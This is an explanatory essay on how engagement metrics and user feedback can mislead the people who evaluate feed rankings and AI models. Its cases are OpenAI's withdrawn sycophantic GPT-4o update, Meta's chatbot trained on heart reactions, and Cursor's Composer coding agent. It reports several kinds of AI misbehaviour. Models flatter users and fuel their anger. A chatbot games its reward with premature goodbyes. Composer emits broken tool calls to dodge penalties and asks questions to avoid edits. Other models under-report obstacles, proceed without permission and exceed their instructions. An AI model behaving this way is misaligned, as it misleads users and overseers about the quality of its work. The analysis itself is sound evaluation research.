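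An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the procedure. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The 1,256 participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, one group saw flagged posts moved far down the feed and another saw extra flagged posts. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

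Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in these feelings in the United States. Both estimates have wide margins of error, from almost zero to over four degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but this did not last until the final survey. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

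Whether an A/B test would have favoured the calmer feed may depend on what it measured. In the 2024 version, the researchers found no significant change in time spent or in the rates of likes and reposts. ScienceBlog and The Decoder, describing the published version, report that people with calmer feeds spent somewhat less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. A platform that measured total time could reject the calmer feed, while one that measured likes per post might adopt it, but neither would learn anything about hostility between the parties.

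A 2026 experiment on the social network Bluesky showed even more clearly how engagement figures can miss a change in what people see. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 Americans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers could control the ranking completely. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Yet it did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so those figures would not have revealed the increase. A third feed limited the influence of the most extreme and prolific users. People given this feed saw less outrage than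 those given the engagement ranking, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. For six months, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted posts likely to bridge political divides or one that added reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, as one would expect after changing feeds built to hold attention, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. X may be optimising something other than time on desktop computers, which is all the extension could affect. Its ranking may also have settled on an option that was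 not the best even by its own measure, as the help-desk program did.

People with the calmer feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that negative news is unpleasant and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued.

### Surveys and holdout groups

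Besides measuring engagement, many platforms ask users directly whether a post interested them, train a model to predict the answers, and include those predictions in the ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that this can make users more likely to come back. But clicks vastly outnumber survey answers, so engagement still dominates the ranking. In 2018, a Facebook team warned that the company's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*.

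Asking people what they want can also mislead, because they may give the answer that sounds best, or want something different when they are tired and scrolling. When Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's tweets by what that person had asked for, anger and hostility fell, mostly because the feed dropped tweets from the other political side. People were more comfortable, but hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Choosing the less hostile tweet whenever two were equally wanted avoided most of this problem.

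How users are asked what they want also affects whether they prefer the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an experiment with personalised feeds, 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, while 29% preferred the baseline. Other participants, who specified their wishes through a structured manual process, split almost evenly. Stated preferences are still informative, however. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that feeds based on what young adults said they wanted resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did.

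Another safeguard is a holdout group, a random set of users a company keeps on an older version for months or years. Twitter kept such a group on a chronological feed for years after it introduced ranking in 2016. A holdout can reveal slow effects that a one-week A/B test misses, such as users gradually losing interest. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. But a holdout only extends the period of measurement. If the company compares the groups only by time spent, it will learn only how the ranking affects time spent. The ranking can also affect the holdout group by changing what authors write. If angry posts reach more people and authors respond by writing more of them, users in the holdout group see those posts too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

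### How much ranking changes people's views

The evidence that feeds change political attitudes is weaker than the evidence about what feeds show people. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues found real but small effects. These results don't contradict the finding that Twitter's ranking chose political tweets people did not want, since a feed can serve its users badly without changing their politics.

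A ranking may also have changed people's opinions even if switching it off has no measurable effect on them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on opinions. Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties.

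The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, particularly conservative activists, and that people keep following such accounts after the ranking is turned off. By the end, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. The groups may also differ in other ways, because the ranked feed is X's default and only 24% of participants had been using the chronological one.

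Some of these follows existed only because users had been randomly assigned to the ranked feed, even though a follow looks like one of the clearest signs of a user's preference. This also affects holdout groups. If a company creates one by switching off ranking for existing users, the accounts they follow still reflect its influence, and the test may show no effect for that reason. A cleaner comparison would need users who had never had the ranked feed, and on a platform that has ranked posts by default for years, those are mostly new users.

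## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On 2 May 2025, a week after the failed launch, OpenAI published an account of how it had trained the GPT-4o update, which checks it had run and why it had gone ahead. This makes the incident easier to reconstruct than the behavior of Twitter's ranking, which researchers had to study by collecting feeds with browser extensions. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation OpenAI had published a few days earlier, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

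### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

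By OpenAI's account, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. This mattered more than it would have a year earlier, because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI admits it had not made this use a primary focus.

### How the training came to reward agreement

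OpenAI trains an update by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal helps determine how the resulting model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on what it has learned about a user.

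OpenAI had a sensible reason to use the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the honest reply scores higher. If thumbs ratings get 30% of the weight, it still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.69. Now suppose two other changes each add 0.03 to the flattering reply's total. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.74 to 0.72, but both together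 put the flattering reply ahead by 0.75 to 0.74, and training starts to favour flattery.

In this example, an engineer who tested any one of the three changes alone, or any two together, would find no problem. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it says each of the main changes in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. The checks on the finished model therefore had to catch any problem that appeared only in the combination.

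### What each check could detect

| Check before launch | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline evaluations** | Performance on fixed test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| **Safety evaluations** | Mostly whether the model helps malicious users, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
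| **Expert testing** | How the model seemed to experienced staff who talked with it | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| **A/B test** | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

Many of OpenAI's offline evaluations, such as the mathematics tests, were external checks. These and its tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

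The safety evaluations mostly tested whether someone with bad intentions could get the model to do harm, whereas a sycophantic reply can harm a user who has no bad intentions. The tests on suicide and health were more relevant, but a model can handle an explicit question about suicide well and still encourage someone to quit their job in anger.

Expert testing had the best chance of finding the problem. The testers knew the Model Spec well, and it explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI had written it before the update produced any replies, so judging the replies against it was close to an external check. The testers were probably also harder to flatter than ordinary users, because praise for a business plan means little to someone who invented the plan to test the model. The check was weaker because OpenAI had not told testers to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned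 about a change in tone and style.

The A/B test used the same kind of signal as the new reward. Training had made the model more likely to write replies that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-up ratings. A good result showed the training had worked, but it gave little reason to think the replies had become better for users. If thumbs ratings favour flattery, the reward and the test both favour it.

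OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users in the trial, and later called this "the wrong call". The offline and safety evaluations had hardly measured sycophancy, so their good results did not count against the testers' concern. The A/B test had also gone well, but it shared the reward's bias, so the testers' impressions were better evidence of whether the update was sycophantic.

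### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It matches OpenAI's account in outline but adds several things that the company had left out.

OpenAI used the A/B test to choose between versions of the update as well as to do a final check. Engineers had built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, and a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into the test. A version that employees called HH stood out. According to four of them, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing between versions this way makes a biased measure more dangerous. If several versions are about equally useful and differ mainly in how much they flatter,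 a choice based on users' reactions will tend to favor the most flattering one.

OpenAI's report mentions "usage patterns" without saying which ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success by April 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company tracks this because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return rates are some evidence of usefulness, since people abandon tools that fail them, but people also come back to things they are attached to. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, and the return rate could be equally high in either case.

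The reporting on return rates also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's proposed remedies. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Whether users return the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it also favoured HH, at least during the trial.

The two accounts differ most on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if testers discussed the problem among themselves but never formally reported it. Hindsight may also have made the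 employees remember the warning as clearer than it was, since they were speaking months after the failure. If their version is right, though, the company had a specific warning about sycophancy.

According to the newspaper, teams that examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the version that OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, was sycophantic too, so the April changes made an existing problem worse instead of creating it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI went back to GG anyway because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

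In March, Altman and other executives had received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These users' ratings and return visits would not have suggested a problem, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update, HH, was available for only a few days, so these cases are mostly evidence about the wider problem rather than the update itself.

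### Why users complained about a version that users had liked

Vocal users began complaining as soon as HH came out, although people in the trial had preferred it. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but there are at least two plausible reasons. An A/B test averages over everyone, so a majority who mildly enjoy the praise can outweigh a minority who can't stand it. Thumbs ratings also don't capture mixed feelings well, so someone who dislikes flattery may well tap thumbs-up on a flattering answer because it is correct. When OpenAI released a less validating model in August 2025, some people complained that it was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend, which suggests that users really were divided.

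Another likely reason is that users could publicly compare the replies they got. A person whose idea ChatGPT calls brilliant can't tell from that conversation whether it says the same to everybody, but can find out from a few strangers' screenshots. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Unlike the tenant with the lease, this user knew the answer before asking, so the question served as a small external check.

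User feedback was still useful, because OpenAI withdrew the update partly in response to it. But the written complaints contained reasons and examples, which the ratings and return visits in the trial could not provide.

### Would a sycophancy test have prevented it?

A simpler, plausible explanation is that OpenAI forgot to test for a known problem. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophancy in models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was working on tests, but none was part of the launch process.

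Engineers can build such a test without much difficulty by writing a fixed set of messages that invite flattery, such as a bad poem or a false claim made with great confidence, and grading whether the model's replies stay honest. OpenAI reports results from a broadly similar test on fixed messages in the system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, with lower scores being better. HH's flattery was obvious enough for the public to notice within a day or two, so a test like this would very probably have caught it.

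OpenAI also measured sycophancy in real conversations during early A/B tests of GPT-5 and found it 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This shows that randomly giving people different versions was a sound method. In the April trial, OpenAI compared the right groups but recorded only whether people liked the replies and came back. If OpenAI had also graded a sample of the replies for sycophancy, the trial could have produced evidence against HH.

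Even a test for sycophancy might not have stopped the launch unless OpenAI had been willing to block a release over a poor score. OpenAI already had evaluations of hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress, not to block releases. A poor sycophancy score would have been harder to dismiss than the testers' impressions, but managers would still have faced much the same choice between acting on a warning and releasing a version that users preferred.

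The choice of baseline also matters. A test that only compared HH's sycophancy with GG's would have treated GG's level as normal. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each could raise sycophancy by 5% undetected, five of them could raise it by 28%. OpenAI still makes comparisons of this kind. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's promise, in its announcement of a warmer GPT-5, of "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality". That comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether the previous level was acceptable.

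Short test messages can also miss problems that build up over a long conversation. After the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. And a sycophancy test can't detect other problems that nobody has thought to test for.

The lack of a sycophancy test explains why no formal result contradicted the A/B test, but not why the A/B test was wrong. Without the A/B test, OpenAI would have had some uneasy testers and no data on sycophancy. The A/B test gave the company a reason to overrule those testers.

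### What OpenAI changed

In its May report, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.

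OpenAI later added more tests. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update that the company prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, and reports a 65–80% fall in replies that handled distress badly. For this launch, OpenAI created new test sets on mental health and emotional reliance and used language models to grade the answers. A year later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered a much wider range of behaviour, including whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its coding work. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also evaluated the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want.

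Commercial pressure continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

The clearest sign that the launch process had changed came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in alignment tests, it was less honest than the previous model about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools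 even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) and other outlets reported.

User ratings would be a poor way to find the first of these faults. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program and reads that all the tests passed will probably be pleased, whether or not the agent ran them. Engineers can compare the agent's report with a record of what it did, which is an external check, like looking at the lease.

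Encouragingly, OpenAI gave up an attractive release over a behaviour problem this time, unlike in April 2025. But the 2025 reforms may not be the only reason. OpenAI had measured results to act on, not just testers' impressions, and it was under much more pressure. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

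Not every decline in honesty now stops a launch. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. It may have judged this decline small enough to accept. In 2025 the company promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, but it still decides how bad a problem must be to do so.

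## Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has published the weights it gave to users' reactions in a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions, and tested them on real users.

### Why they chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold on a reply and choose a heart. Han and colleagues wanted to learn from ordinary users because paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers write, and may reward qualities most users don't care about. They looked for a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and connected to long-term satisfaction.

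To test that connection, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A first-day heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. A similar increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and a similar increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

The link between hearts and staying is weak. If half of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds means that about 52% do. The link also comes from comparing different people. Han and colleagues adjusted for how many prompts users sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but people who give hearts may already have liked the chatbot and would have come back anyway. Getting one more heart from the same person may not make that person more likely to return.

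### How the training worked

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies get a heart. To give the reward model enough hearts to learn from, the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had one. Each example contained a reply, the conversation before it, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The trained reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

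The label 0 therefore covers both a reply that helped somebody who never uses hearts and a reply that made somebody give up.

The researchers then trained the chatbot with three reward models. The helpfulness model, which predicted which replies annotators would find helpful, had a weight of 0.7, and the safety model, which penalised unsafe replies, had a weight of 0.3. The heart model had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Each model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not directly penalise replies to the heart model's prompts, although training on the other prompts made the chatbot more helpful in general.

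| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight on hearts** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Hearts per million replies** | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| **Average helpfulness score** | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| **Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts** | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| **Replies containing "bye"** | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the A/B test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version (margin of error about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the aggressive one (19% to 37%). These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every reply as independent, even though one enthusiastic user can give several hearts. The aggressive version's gain is clearly real, but the moderate version's might be due to chance.

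The most obvious change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where users had also given most of them before.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the σ formula for reward models, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Against the moderate version, they would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time. These figures are rough because they use averages, but they suggest either a modest loss spread over many replies or a serious loss in a few.

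### A chatbot that says goodbye too early

People often give a heart at the end of a good conversation, which is also when chatbots tend to say goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The goodbye was mostly a sign that the conversation had gone well, but training rewarded the chatbot for saying it.

One user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. After another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, then repeated it after each further message. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some of the missing questions were probably filler, such as "How can I help you further?", but others would have been useful. The tenant might have got a correct answer if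 the chatbot had first asked what her lease said about notice.

Another Meta team, which works on chat characters, found a similar problem with the thumbs-up button. Nie and colleagues report that users often skip the button when the chatbot asks for clarification and tap it once they get a concrete answer. A model that predicts these taps therefore scores the clarifying question too low, even though it made the answer possible.

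The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. In a million replies, the aggressive version says "bye" about 20,800 more times than the baseline. If each of those replies has a 0.2% chance of a heart instead of 0.1%, they add about 21 hearts, out of a total increase of 280. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. Removing every unnecessary goodbye would therefore have left the chatbot with nearly all of its extra hearts, and with any other behavior it had learned to get them.

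### What the silent users thought

Even with the aggressive version, only 1,280 of every million replies got a heart. If the 20,800 extra goodbyes annoyed everyone who received them, the heart count would fall by at most about 21, the number of hearts that ordinary replies in their place would have earned. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two versions by nearly 50 hearts per million replies, so Meta could have ruined one reply in fifty without being able to detect it from the heart count.

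Reactions are rare in other products too. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found ratings on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, in a coding assistant used by Google's developers. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 conversations with a popular Chinese assistant. Users clicked "dislike" 65 times but repeated a request 10,337 times.

Many dissatisfied users do leave evidence in their messages, which a count of taps would miss. About 7% of the turns that Nam and colleagues studied had a negative tone, over ten times the share with any rating. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) points out that satisfied users often just end the conversation, so they may leave even less evidence. A chatbot that says goodbye too early makes these endings harder to interpret, because a user who responds by leaving, without repeating the request,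 looks in the logs like one who got what they wanted.

### What the 0.95 correlation shows

Before using the heart model in training, Han and colleagues tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They used it to score each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average score with the change in the rate of hearts when that version was A/B tested. The correlation was 0.95. They concluded that the heart model would be "highly useful for gating model releases", meaning that Meta could block any version whose score predicted fewer hearts.

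The correlation is impressive, but it compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether the replies were good for users. Han and colleagues found that their heart model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. They say the model alone would mainly measure positive tone, and they recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

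None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some starting policy, but ending up with a worse result on the true goal than that policy achieved. For example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a traffic policy trained to raise average speed can make commutes longer than they are with ordinary human driving. Hearts might likewise be a fair guide to quality only among chatbots that aren't trained to earn them.

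The heart model remained good at predicting hearts. Its average score rose by about 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the margins of error for the real increases. Users gave the aggressive version more hearts, so training had not simply found replies that scored well on the reward model without appealing to users. For the same reason, an A/B test that counted hearts could not expose the problem.

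Nie and colleagues describe a failure that such a test caught. On prompts from real users, their reward model rated replies from a new version, V12, above those from its predecessor 70.7% of the time. When they released V12, people used the product about as regularly as before, and active users used it 2.9% less. Users' behavior exposed the error because the reward model had wrongly predicted how users would react.

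For a version trained on the heart model, a high score from that same model is weak evidence that it should be released, because training has already searched for replies that score well. Both heart-trained versions would have passed Meta's proposed check, the aggressive one by a wider margin. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from grading checklists and also tracked an independent score. On medical questions, the independent score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. Anyone who approved versions by the training score would have replaced a better model with a worse one. In earlier experiments reviewed by Wang and colleagues, the gap between training and independent scores grew predictably as optimisation got stronger.

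A training score can still serve as a warning. After V12, Nie and colleagues treated a win rate above 65% as a sign that something had gone wrong, and aimed for about 60%.

### Can tuning the weights solve the problem?

Han and colleagues learned of the problem from the helpfulness score and from reading replies. The fall in helpfulness is telling because training also optimized for that score and gave it the largest weight. But the score is still an internal check because it rests on annotators' reactions. Reading a reply next to the message it answers is closer to an external check. The user had already written "hello" when the chatbot said goodbye, and the reply plainly doesn't fit the message.

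The researchers acknowledge that reading doesn't scale well, and it can also miss subtler changes. They could count the goodbyes automatically only after they had noticed them.

In their summary of the A/B test, the researchers answer "yes" to "visible reward hacking" for the aggressive version and "no" for the moderate one, because the moderate version did not say goodbye over and over. But it said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. The reply that answered a greeting with a farewell, which they call "reward-hacky", comes from a comparison of the moderate version with the baseline. The moderate version had about 60% of the aggressive version's increase in goodbyes but only about 35% of its increase in hearts. If helpfulness is the true goal, both versions meet the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, since both scored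 below the baseline on helpfulness.

Han and colleagues argue that the trade-off is manageable. They expect that, with a fixed amount of training, giving another goal more weight will reduce helpfulness somewhat, and they think the moderate version balances the goals well. They found that trying several weights and comparing the results was an effective way to limit the loss. Their position is reasonable, since warmth has some value, particularly for people who come to a chatbot for company, and the moderate version's helpfulness score fell only a little.

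But a developer who tunes the weights has to decide when to stop, and the number of hearts couldn't show when, because it was still increasing at the highest weight tested. The reasons to prefer the moderate version came from the helpfulness score and from people reading replies. Tuning can therefore limit only the harms that some other check measures. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high. This should allow a goodbye to someone who is leaving and discourage one to someone who has just said hello.

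They also propose exploring other signals, such as trust or whether users return. Measuring return visits would test the original reason for choosing hearts, which the A/B test did not do because it measured only hearts. But a chatbot trained to increase return visits could learn to make leaving difficult. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) documents companion apps that ignore a user's goodbye, ask more questions or imply that the user is hurting them by going.

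Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, partly because thumbs-up ratings also cluster around friendly goodbyes. So they used such models only to help pick training examples.

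## Cursor's coding agent retrained every few hours on user behaviour

Meta trained its chatbot on hearts and then tested the result. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, repeats this cycle of training and testing several times a day with its own model, Composer. Composer is a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code when a developer asks for a change. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), which Cursor published in March, explains how the company trains Composer on users' reactions and describes two ways this went wrong.

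### From user reactions to a new version in five hours

Coding agents mostly learn in simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, so they also train theirs on real sessions.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of words) from sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model to earn more of them. Cursor then runs a set of tests on the new version, including CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a way to keep training close to the work Cursor's users do. If the scores don't fall significantly, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model learns from sessions with itself or a very recent version. Training on older sessions would be more likely to push a behaviour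 past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so the two smaller changes are hard to judge. Waiting time is a direct measure of the software, whereas the other two figures depend on what users notice.

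### Failures that dropped out of the data

To read a file or run a program, Composer writes a tool call, a command in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and it avoided the negative reward because those examples were discarded.

Broken calls became more common even though discarded examples teach the model nothing directly. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer solves 20% of the time, a genuine attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Other responses must then become more likely, and broken calls can be among them because they are discarded and never lose points. On a task that Composer solves 90% of the time, a genuine attempt scores +0.8 on average, so training reinforces it. This process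 requires no plan, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick.

An invented example shows what it does to the records. Out of 100 tasks, 70 are easy and Composer solves 90% of them, while 30 are hard and it solves 20%. That makes 63 + 6 = 69 successes. Now suppose every hard task ends in a broken call, which Cursor discards:

| | Composer attempts every task | Composer breaks off every hard task |
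|---|---|---|
| **Tasks left in the log** | 100 | 70 |
| **Successes** | 69 | 63 |
| **Success rate in the log** | 69% | 90% |
| **True success rate** | 69% | 63% |

The recorded success rate rises by 21 percentage points while users get six fewer tasks done. Someone who studied only the remaining log could not distinguish this agent from one that had received 70 easy tasks and attempted them all. But a count of the discarded examples would show that 30% of the tasks were missing from the log. This internal check would work for the same reason as the one that exposed the SuperLocalMemory learner, because in both cases the evidence existed but the learner never received it.

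To fix this, Cursor counted broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then earns −1, worse than the −0.6 for trying, and the log shows the true 63%.

The tests before each release might have caught the problem, since an agent that stops partway through hard tasks also fails them on a benchmark. But frequent releases make each decline small. If the six-point drop built up evenly over 20 releases, which could take just over four days, each version would lose 0.3 points. That is one or two tasks on a 500-task benchmark, and chance can easily change the score by more. Comparing a new version with one from the week before would be much more likely to show the decline than comparing it with the previous release.

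### Questions in place of edits

The second problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it did not write. Meta's heart-trained chatbot, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk, the reward function never began to discourage questions. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor changed the reward function, and the rate stabilised.

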